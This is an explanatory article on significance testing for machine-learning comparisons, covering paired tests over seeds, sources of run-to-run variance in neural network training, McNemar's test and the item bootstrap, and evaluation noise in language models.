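# Significance testing when machine-learning methods are trained and scored repeatedly on the same data

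## What is being compared, and what a significance test reports

Machine-learning researchers use significance tests to judge whether a difference in measured performance is larger than chance would readily produce. Usually they are comparing a new training method, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, with an established one. A researcher runs each method several times, scores every resulting model on the same test data, and reports the difference between the two average scores with a p-value. The runs are repeated because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights of a neural network and the order of its training examples, so the same method produces a slightly different model, with a slightly different score, each time.

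Suppose a researcher sets up a typical experiment to compare a new method, B, with a baseline, A. The researcher trains each method five times on the same training data and scores all ten models on the same 2,000 test items, which are examples with known right answers. A run consists of training a model once and then scoring it. The two methods share their seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. The first run of each method uses seed 1, the second uses seed 2, and so on.

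| Seed | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 91.1 | 91.6 | 0.5 |

Method B is ahead by 0.5 percentage points, or ten test items in 2,000. A paired t-test on the last column gives p = 0.03. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant, so a paper would probably report that B significantly outperforms A. But "B outperforms A" can mean three different things, and whether the p-value supports the claim depends on which one is meant.

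### Three questions

The comparison might be between two particular trained models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, imagines a company that trains a classifier for blood cells, builds it into an instrument and sells the instrument. The company needs to know which of the available classifiers will make fewer mistakes on future cells, not how the training procedure would perform if someone ran it again.

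Dietterich's contrasting case is an email program that learns to filter junk mail. The company ships the training method, which retrains on each user's messages, so it needs the method that does better on average over training sets it will never see. A researcher may have a broader question, which is what method works well on many kinds of problem. Dietterich thought this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". His taxonomy has nine questions because it also separates measuring accuracy from choosing between candidates, and large samples from small ones. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) reduces the comparisons to three: trained models on one task, training methods on one task, and training methods across tasks.

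Statisticians have a vocabulary for what separates these. A fixed factor is one whose particular values interest the experimenter. A random factor takes its values from a large pool, and the experimenter wants to generalise to values not yet seen. Sorted that way, the three questions look like this:

| Claim | Fixed | Random | One observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained model beats that one | the two models | test items | a test item |
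| This method beats that one on this task | the two methods | training data, seeds, test items | a fresh training of both methods |
| This method beats that one across tasks | the two methods | tasks, and everything random within a task | a task |

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Williams would average over initial weights even when comparing trained models, which moves some way towards comparing methods. When comparing methods, he is willing to ignore the variation from test items if the test set is large.

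The same experiment therefore has three different sample sizes, depending on the claim. A claim about the best model from each method (seed 1 for A, seed 5 for B) rests on 2,000 observations, and the other eight models matter only because the researcher picked these two from the ten. A claim about the methods rests on five observations, which vary only the seed because every run used the same training data. A claim about tasks in general rests on one observation, the single dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, states that the sample size in such comparisons is the number of datasets, however many items each contains and however often the researcher resamples them. Retraining on a single dataset, however many times, can't show how B performs on others.

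Most research papers propose methods, so the middle row of the table is usually the relevant one. This comparison is demanding because a test of methods has to allow for four sources of variation, which Dietterich lists: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, the randomness inside training, and mislabelled test items, which limit how low any method's error rate can go. A large test set reduces the variation from the choice of test items. To see the effects of training data and randomness inside training, researchers have to train the method repeatedly and measure how much its accuracy changes.

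### From five differences to a p-value

Null hypothesis significance testing (NHST) starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. This hypothesis is usually stated too imprecisely. In Dietterich's full statement, a model trained by A and a model trained by B have the same probability of misclassifying a test item, where the probability is over random draws of both the training set and the item. If the training set is fixed, the same equation becomes a hypothesis about two particular trained models. A researcher can easily reject one of these hypotheses and not the other.

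Next comes a measure of how surprising the data would be under the null hypothesis. In the example the five differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of s = 0.34. The mean of five numbers is steadier than any one of them, and its own expected spread, the standard error, is

s / √n = 0.34 / √5 = 0.15 points.

The t statistic is the mean difference counted in standard errors:

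t = 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.3.

If the true mean difference is zero and the five differences are independent draws from a normal distribution, t follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom and is at least 3.3 away from zero, in either direction, 3 per cent of the time. This 3 per cent is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

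A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3 per cent chance that the methods are equally good, or a 97 per cent chance that B is better. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, quote published machine-learning papers that make mistakes of this kind. The mistake is natural because the researcher wanted to know the probability that B is better.

A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 makes a Type I error by declaring a difference where none exists. If the test's assumptions hold, this happens in 5 per cent of experiments in which there is no difference. Missing a real difference is a Type II error, and power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size. If B's true advantage were 0.5 points and the differences had a true standard deviation of 0.34, a test on five pairs of runs would detect the advantage about 70 per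 cent of the time and miss it in about three experiments out of ten. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai (2026) make this point in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, where they criticise the many papers that describe a new method as "on par" with a baseline after two or three runs.

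A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form. The 95 per cent interval here is 0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.15, or about 0.1 to 0.9 points, where 2.78 is the cut-off from Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95 per cent of experiments, again if the assumptions hold. The interval excludes zero, as it must when p is below 0.05, but it also shows that B's advantage might be tiny or nearly a full point.

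When a paper reports many tests, the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one Type I error among them. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant. Corrections for multiple tests aim to control one of these rates. Bonferroni's correction, for example, requires a smaller p-value from each test.

### Why pairing helps

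The calculation used only the column of differences, not the two columns of raw accuracies. A researcher who forgot that the runs shared seeds would treat the two columns as unrelated samples and get a standard error of 0.29 instead of 0.15. The p-value would then be 0.13, so the difference would no longer count as significant.

A simple model that Williams sets out explains the gap. Write the score of method i under condition j as

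z_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij,

where μ is the overall average, α_i the effect of the method (fixed), β_j the effect of the condition (random), and ε_ij whatever is left over. Williams applies the model to test items, training sets and tasks in turn, and in the example the condition is the seed. Subtract one method's score from the other's under the same condition and β_j drops out:

d_j = α_B − α_A + (ε_Bj − ε_Aj).

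Anything that raises or lowers both methods' scores together no longer adds noise to the comparison. A and B both had their worst score on seed 2, but the difference between them on that seed was unremarkable. The variance (squared standard deviation) of the difference is the sum of the two methods' variances minus twice their covariance: 0.195 + 0.240 − 2 × 0.160 = 0.115. Demšar describes the gain from pairing across datasets in the same terms.

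Pairing by test item is often the more powerful version, because some items are hard for every model. Pairing by seed is also common. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two agent architectures in a grid-world environment, both trained on the same 30 seeds, and pairs them by seed in every comparison. Pairing helps only when the paired scores are positively correlated, and the invented example assumes a generously high correlation. The same seed number may produce unrelated initial weights in two different network designs. The covariance is then near zero, the variance does not shrink, and the researcher loses degrees of freedom (four in the example, against eight for the unpaired test) without any benefit.

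### How significance testing entered machine learning

Early machine-learning research gave testing little priority. Drummond and Japkowicz, in *Warning*, trace the change to the late 1980s. A report on the 1987 conference of the AAAI, the American artificial-intelligence society, noted growing concern with validating claims, and Langley argued in an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning* for more attention to performance. The UCI collection of public datasets then made it easy to compare algorithms, and such comparisons became routine. In 1997 Salzberg described a culture that "insists on a convincing evaluation of new ideas".

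Statistical tests came into use as a result. Benavoli and colleagues, who want the field to abandon null hypothesis significance testing, credit Salzberg and Dietterich, and later Demšar, with its adoption. Demšar reviewed the papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003. He found that between a quarter and a half of those comparing classifiers used some statistical procedure, and that t-tests on pairs of methods were almost the only tests of significance.

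Practice has stayed uneven. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes language-model evaluation as running on a "highest number is best" mentality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (Those papers mostly compare finished models, so the figure says little about papers that propose training methods.)

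Conferences have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. In 2021, the author checklist of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had a single line about error bars. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how that line grew into a long paragraph of statistical instructions, and objects that nobody has shown that such rules improve the papers. Even he finds it reasonable to ask whether a result is stable when the researcher reruns the code. The most valuable instruction in the current checklist may be to state which "factors of variability" the error bars capture, such as the division into training and test data or the initialisation. To do this, authors must decide which of the three questions their experiment addresses.

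### Two assumptions behind the number

The p-value of 0.03 is valid only if the five differences are independent. If some observations partly repeat others, n is too large, the standard error is too small and p is too low. In an example from Williams, a classifier had to decide, for each second of video, whether a given mouse was visible. The 20,343 seconds in the test set came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. Neighbouring seconds in a clip are nearly alike, so Williams averaged within each combination and set n to 176. If the seconds within each combination had been identical, using n = 20,343 would have made the standard error almost eleven times too small.

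The same mistake can occur with repeated training. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) ran ten seeds on each of at most four cross-validation folds, a fold being one of several divisions of a dataset into training and test parts. That gives up to forty scores per method, but the ten scores from each fold share the same data, and the paper calls it pseudoreplication to count them as independent. In the invented example, the seeds are independent and the data never change, so it is safe to assume the scores are independent for those fixed data. The assumption would fail if the researcher had drawn a new random split for each run, because the training sets would overlap. A corrected t-test exists for that case.

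The other assumption, which arithmetic cannot check, is that the spread among the observations reflects the uncertainty the claim is about. The five differences vary because the seeds vary. Every run used the same 2,000 test items, so the differences do not show what would happen with another 2,000. For a single model with 91.1 per cent accuracy, the draw of items alone gives a standard error of 0.64 points. Much of that error cancels when two models are scored on the same items, but some remains. Knopov and Shvai show that if B happens to suit this particular test set better than A does, the advantage appears in every run, does not shrink as runs are added, and does not affect the spread between them.

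So the 0.03 bears on whether B would stay ahead, on average, under new seeds with this training data and this test set. That can be a good question. Knopov and Shvai think benchmark comparisons are usually about the difference on the test set at hand, and *Memory or a Clock?* likewise includes the variation between maps only for claims about new maps. A claim about new items from the same source must also account for item-level variance, which comes from the random draw of test items. A claim about other benchmarks requires results on other benchmarks.

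The opposite mismatch occurs when a researcher computes the spread over test items and presents the result as a finding about training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, warns that its 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". Training data raise the same problem. Nadeau and Bengio complained long ago that most significance tests in the machine-learning literature ignored the choice of training set.

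## How far scores move when the same method is retrained

When only the seed changes between runs, their spread leaves out every source of variation that the seed does not control.

### What a new seed changes

Many methods have sources of randomness besides the initial weights and the data order. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and data augmentation makes random changes to the examples, such as cropping or flipping an image. One seed often controls all of this, but the score also depends on things the seed doesn't control.

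| Source of variation | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order, dropout, augmentation | Yes |
| Tiny differences in hardware arithmetic | No, they vary even under a fixed seed |
| Choice of training examples | Only if the seed also draws a new split |
| Choice of test items | Only if the seed also draws a new split |
| Search for hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Not if the researcher tuned once |

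The hardware differences arise because software libraries for graphics processors use fast operations that do not always produce exactly the same result. Researchers can usually turn these operations off, but they cannot control the variation with a random seed.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each, and found that the initial weights affected accuracy about as much as the other sources did. Their network scored about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware arithmetic. When everything varied at once, it was 0.26 points, compared with the roughly 0.47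 expected if the sources contributed independently.

Training amplifies any difference, however small. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten points, and over many such runs the final accuracies varied roughly as much as with any other source of randomness. Fixing the initial weights therefore reduces the variation very little if the data order still changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs per setting, these numbers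 are too close to tell apart.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended the measurements to sources of variation that usually stay fixed when the seed changes. They trained 200 times for each source on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. To vary the data, they repeatedly drew a training set with replacement from the available examples and tested on the examples left over. This changed scores more than any other source did. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as varying the data order.

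They also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search and holding everything else fixed. On average, the search produced as much variance as the initial weights, the source most people think of. A researcher who tunes once, keeps one dataset and changes only the seed therefore misses the variance from the search and from the data, which is the largest source. This matters because the total variation was comparable to the improvements between successive published records on CIFAR-10 and on a sentiment benchmark.

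Each new draw of the data changed the training set and the test set together, so the variance from data combines the effects of both. The resulting spread closely matched √(p(1 − p)/M), the standard error for one fixed model with accuracy p on M test items. Most of the variance from data therefore seems to come from the limited number of test items rather than the choice of training examples.

### What more runs and more test items each reduce

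Suppose a researcher trains one method R times and scores every model on the same M test items. The variance of the average score has three parts:

Var(average) = σ²_run / R + σ²_item / M + σ²_run×item / (R × M)

Here σ²_run is the variance in the trained models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of items. The item variance, σ²_item, arises because some items are harder than others for every model. The last term covers cases where one model happens to get an item right that other models trained with the same method miss. *Memory or a Clock?* uses a formula of this form, with maps in place of items and an extra term for randomness in the evaluation.

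Only more runs shrink σ²_run / R, only more test items shrink σ²_item / M, and either shrinks the last term. The same formula applies to the differences between two methods' scores, where the middle term reflects only items that suit one method better than the other.

The observed variance in scores between runs on a shared test set of M items estimates σ²_run + σ²_run×item / M. The first term reflects differences in quality between runs, and the second reflects each run's luck on particular items.

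The main source of variation depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed two public collections of repeatedly trained models. MultiBERTs contains 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained on general text from a different seed and then fine-tuned (trained further) on specific tasks. The other collection has 1,000 copies of a small image classifier. The last column below shows the results of applying the binomial formula to their reported accuracies.

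| Task | Runs | Test items | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Standard error from items, one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 25 | 9,815 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 25 | 872 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| RTE (same question as MNLI, smaller dataset) | 25 | 277 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The first three rows use the same recipe, yet the spread across runs is nearly thirty times larger on RTE than on MNLI. The distributions also differ in shape. A minority of the 1,000 image classifiers scored poorly, the worst 8 points below the median, and an experiment with five runs could easily include none of these.

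The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning can also be estimated separately with MultiBERTs, because each of the 25 pretrained models was fine-tuned with five different seeds. Knopov and Shvai attribute 38 per cent of the variance between the 125 runs to the pretraining seed on SST-2 and MNLI, and 13 per cent on RTE, where the share is barely distinguishable from zero. They attribute the rest to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times therefore misses a sizeable part of the variance on SST-2 and MNLI, which matters if the methods being compared differ in pretraining.

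Fixing the fine-tuning seed and varying only the pretraining seed does less harm than the reverse. When Knopov and Shvai did this, the variance stayed within 20 per cent of the total. This fits the instability that Summers and Dinneen found, because a different starting model probably changes the course of fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning seed is the same.

### Fine-tuning runs that vary more than the test set

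Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, report some of the largest spreads. They trained nine kinds of model on up to three text-classification tasks, with 100 seeds for each combination. For comparison, they estimated item-level variation by bootstrapping the test set (resampling its items with replacement and recomputing the score). The table gives standard deviations of F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, for the five transformer models. Each cell shows the deviation across seeds, then across resampled items.

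| Model | Sentiment | Fake news | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.111 / 0.006 | 0.042 / 0.016 | 0.117 / 0.011 |
| RoBERTa | 0.179 / 0.013 | 0.091 / 0.006 | 0.151 / 0.010 |
| XLNet | 0.209 / 0.014 | 0.073 / 0.015 | 0.083 / 0.011 |
| BART | not tested | not tested | 0.210 / 0.009 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 0.020 / 0.012 |

In most cells, retraining moves the score several times as much as resampling the items does, and often ten times as much or more. Scores for the four older statistical methods that Yuan and Zobel tested, such as logistic regression, barely changed with the seed. Yuan and Zobel point out that papers have claimed one of these transformers beats another by less than 0.02.

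These figures should not be taken as typical of transformers, because Yuan and Zobel used the same fixed settings for all the models on a task and did not tune each one. Some runs appear to have failed outright. In the bootstrap results for fake news, RoBERTa has an accuracy of 0.67 and a recall of exactly 0.50 with no variation, and 0.50 is the recall a two-way classifier gets by giving every item the same answer. If only some seeds lead to this failure, the standard deviation will be very large, and a better learning rate might remove much of it. Yuan and Zobel reply that tuning would be a fair demand only if researchers could legitimately pick a seed after seeing validation or test results, but this does not address the choice of learning rate.

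Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the same problem with a much newer model of about 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to reason in Greek and compared datasets and training schedules on a 1,000-question test. When they later retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

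Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. The comparison is loose because their figure for training variation, 7.7 points, is the range from the lowest score to the highest. If ±3.4 is a 95 per cent margin, the standard error from items is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times that. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and the paper gives a 95 per cent interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. One low-scoring run accounts for nearly all of the spread. In that run the model left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, against 10 and 3 per cent in the others, so its low score may partly reflect formatting. Other measures hardly changed. For example, the model's typical reasoning was entirely in Greek in all three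 runs.

### Whether a higher-scoring run is a better model

Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argued that for standard training, differences in scores between runs mostly don't reflect differences in quality. The paper's subtitle called this variance "harmless and inevitable". The current version is titled *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*.

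Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, because they had been lucky with particular images.

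To measure this luck, Jordan supposed that the trained models make independent errors: a run that misses one image is no more likely than usual to miss another. If ε_i is the share of runs that get item i wrong, the variance of the test score across runs is then

(1 / M²) × Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i).

If all runs had the same true accuracy, the run-by-item part of the earlier decomposition would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points between their scores. The observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of just 0.033 points, so about 95 per cent of the variance between runs was luck on the items.

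The "inevitable" part of the claim depends on calibration. If a method is calibrated, then among the images that 30 to 40 per cent of its trained models label "cat", 30 to 40 per cent really are cats. Jordan proves that when a method is calibrated on a two-class task and its trained models differ little in true quality, the variance of their test-set scores is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test items. Method A in the previous section's invented example had an error rate of 8.9 per cent on 2,000 items, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47 points. Its five scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 points, so they are no more spread out than the scores of five equally good models would be.

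Variation between runs still matters when comparing methods. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 0.21, so an advantage of 0.3 points could easily be luck. The finding matters more for choosing a remedy. When the noise comes from the run-by-item term, a larger test set reduces it as effectively as more runs do, and keeping the best-scoring seed improves scores on new data by almost nothing.

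Jordan also found cases where the runs really did differ in quality:

- **Short training.** After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 in true accuracy.
- **Unstable fine-tuning.** Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase task, the larger version of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which 2.08 was real. For the smaller version the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.
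- **Test data unlike the training data.** Networks trained on the photographs of ImageNet differed by 0.034 points in true accuracy on similar photographs, and by 0.257 on sketches.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) replicated the main result with 10,000 runs per setting. The variance in true accuracy was at least five times smaller than the variance in test-set accuracy, even though training lasted at most 20 passes over the training data. This suggests that the result depends on how fully training has converged rather than on how long it lasts.

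For the models they analysed, Knopov and Shvai report how strongly the runs agree on which items they get right, which is enough to calculate how much scores would vary between runs if errors were independent. The predicted spread is 0.21 points for MNLI and 0.50 for SST-2, almost exactly the observed 0.21 and 0.49, so the 25 models may well be equally good on those tasks. The runs did differ in quality on RTE, where the predicted spread is 2.3 points and the observed spread is 6.1, and for the small image classifiers, where the figures are 0.3 and 1.4.

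Jordan's argument cannot explain Yuan and Zobel's results either. Luck in which test items a model gets right can produce no more variation than the bootstrap shows, and most of their transformers varied far more than that. Some of their trained models were much worse than others. Earlier work that Jordan cites suggests that raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate can reduce this kind of instability in fine-tuning.

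### Large language models

A large language model's score can vary even without retraining, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in comparisons paired by question. Averaging several answers to each question therefore greatly reduces the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest difference that would count as significant from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

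The effect of evaluation noise also depends on the summary a researcher chooses. *Memory or a Clock?* replayed saved reinforcement-learning agents without retraining them. Randomness in a single evaluation accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between seeds in final success rate with one architecture and 37 per cent with the other. It accounted for 76 per cent when the summary was a yes/no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. Replaying changed that verdict for 8 of 30 agents.

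None of this measures what would happen if someone trained the model again, though the word "seed" can suggest that it does. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports "seed variance" for a vision-language model, with standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds. We would expect small deviations, because the model was the same each time and always chose its most probable output. The paper rightly warns against using this variance to judge whether two models differ.

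Researchers can rarely afford to repeat pretraining, so most of the evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Models that differed only in seed agreed moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Similar total scores with different individual answers are what one would expect from Jordan's account.

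Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), using eight seeds, and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly even when the data order was fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters to test whether training on artificial data first helps. The baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, and the gains over it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the main conclusion looks reliable. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

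Run-to-run variance can also be small compared with the effects under study, particularly when researchers measure loss instead of accuracy. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with 16 combinations of design changes and repeated each run with a second seed. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0036 in loss, while the most useful change lowered the loss by 0.098. Sengupta had first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects themselves. That estimate was nearly six times too high, and it hid a benefit that the repeats revealed.

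For larger models, researchers usually extrapolate the variance between seeds from smaller ones. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text for pretraining, ran five seeds only at its smallest scale, 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. At that scale, the worst run with the new method beat the best run with the old one. It remains an assumption that the variance is similar at larger scales.

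Instead of retraining, one can measure how much a benchmark score fluctuates between the last few saved checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this fluctuation closely tracks the noise from retraining with new initial weights (R² = 0.82) or a new data order (R² = 0.86). It is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but because the checkpoints all come from one run, they can't be used to estimate how often another run would go wrong, as two of the ten largest PolyPythias models did.

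## Why a test over test items cannot judge a training method

A researcher who has trained each method only once can still compute a p-value, usually with a significance test over the thousands of items in the test set. This test can be valid for comparing the two trained models. But the test results all come from a single run of each method, so they contain no information about how another run would score.

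### Comparing two trained models

McNemar's test is the standard choice when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that the researcher in the first section's example had used only seed 5, with which A scored 91.3 per cent and B 92.3 per cent on the 2,000 test items. The answers might divide like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,791 | 35 |
| A wrong | 55 | 119 |

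Only 90 items separate the two models, and the test ignores the rest. If the models were equally accurate on the population of items that the test set represents, each of the 90 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(55 − 35)² / (55 + 35) = 4.4

Under the null hypothesis this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.035.

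The item bootstrap, which Yuan and Zobel used to estimate item-level variation, serves the same purpose for scores that are not simple counts, such as F1. The researcher recomputes the difference between the two models on thousands of resampled test sets and uses the spread of those differences to estimate the standard error. In the example, the standard error would be about 0.47 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 points.

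Both procedures assume that the items are independent draws from some population. If they are, the researcher can conclude that this B model is probably more accurate than this A model on further items from the same source. Dietterich's company, which builds one trained classifier into an instrument, needs this conclusion.

This does not show that B is the better method. With seed 3 instead of seed 5, B is ahead by only two items. If the models again disagreed on 90 items, the split would be 46 to 44 and p would be 0.83. If the researcher had trained A and B with different seeds from each other, A might even have come out ahead. Of the 25 possible pairings of the five A runs with the five B runs, A is ahead in five and level in two. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for methods that are impractical to train more than once. He warned that it does not account for variation from training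 data or from randomness in training, so researchers should rely on it only when they believe this variation is small.

Hagmann (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning Experiments*, argues that common practice blurs the distinction between comparing training methods and comparing trained models. In machine translation, for example, researchers typically train each method under many settings, keep the model that does best on development data (examples set aside for choosing between models), and compare the two selected models on the test set. They want to know which method will produce more accurate models for a given task and amount of training data, but they have compared only two particular models. Hagmann counts the seed among the settings they have implicitly fixed.

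### One method tested against itself

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They trained one neural network design 100,000 times on each of seven text-labelling tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in news articles, changing only the random numbers between runs. They randomly divided the models into two groups of 50,000, treated the groups as two methods, and compared models across the groups using the item bootstrap.

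The "methods" are identical, so any claim that one is better is false, and a suitable test should give p below 0.05 in only 5 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the actual percentage.

| Task | Single runs, item bootstrap | Best of 50 runs, item bootstrap | 25 runs each, t-test on run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5 | 29.1 | 4.7 |
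| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Names, English (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Names, German (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2 | 25.7 | 4.8 |
| Names, German (GermEval 2014) | 26.8 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

Reimers and Gurevych stress that the bootstrap is not at fault. Many of the significant results probably reflect real differences between the two trained models, since two runs on the ACE events task could differ by as much as 9 points of F1. The mistake is to attribute a difference between runs to the training method.

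A short calculation explains the size of the error. The item bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two models would vary with new items. The actual differences between pairs of runs also vary because some trained models are better than others. If the actual standard deviation is k times the one that the bootstrap estimates, the share of significant results is

P(|Z| > 1.96 / k),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is 5 per cent when k = 1, 33 per cent when k = 2 and 51 per cent when k = 3. Reimers and Gurevych report how large a difference had to be to reach significance and how large a difference 5 per cent of pairs exceeded. The ratio of the two is roughly k. It ranges from 1.2 to 2.2 across the seven tasks, and the formula then predicts the observed percentages to within three points on every task.

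When trained models barely differ in true quality, the formula gives a k close to 1, and an item test between single runs has nearly the right Type I error rate, even for a claim about methods. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks barely differed in true quality, and the MultiBERTs models appear to differ just as little on MNLI and SST-2. But a researcher can't tell from one run per method whether k is close to 1.

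Keeping only the best of each method's 50 runs does little to make the comparison fair, because a high development score is partly luck with the development items. The rank correlation between development and test scores was at most 0.42, and on one task it was slightly negative. Two models can have the same development score even when one is really several points better. The researcher then keeps one of them by chance, and the difference shows up in the test scores. Selecting from 100 runs instead of 50 left the rate for English names at about 21 per cent.

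For the last column of the table, Reimers and Gurevych treated each run's score as one observation. They compared 25 runs from each group with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and the error rate was close to 5 per cent on every task. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which uses only the ranks of paired differences, did equally well. It needs at least six pairs of runs to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, because with five pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

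### Counting every answer as an observation

A researcher with several runs can combine the two approaches by applying McNemar's test to the pooled answers, but these answers are not independent. Five runs on 2,000 items, for example, give 10,000 answers per method. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MultiBERTs* that all the answers from one run depend on the same trained model, and all the answers to one item depend on how hard that item is.

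The problem is easiest to see with a method that involves no randomness. Retraining it on the same data five times produces five copies of the same model. If both methods in the McNemar example were like this, pooling the five runs would turn the 55 and 35 items into 275 and 175. The test statistic would rise from 4.4 to 22 and p would fall from 0.035 to about 0.000002, although the researcher had learned nothing new. Real runs are not exact copies, but their results overlap heavily. All 25 MultiBERTs models that Knopov and Shvai analysed got the same 82 per cent of the SST-2 items right.

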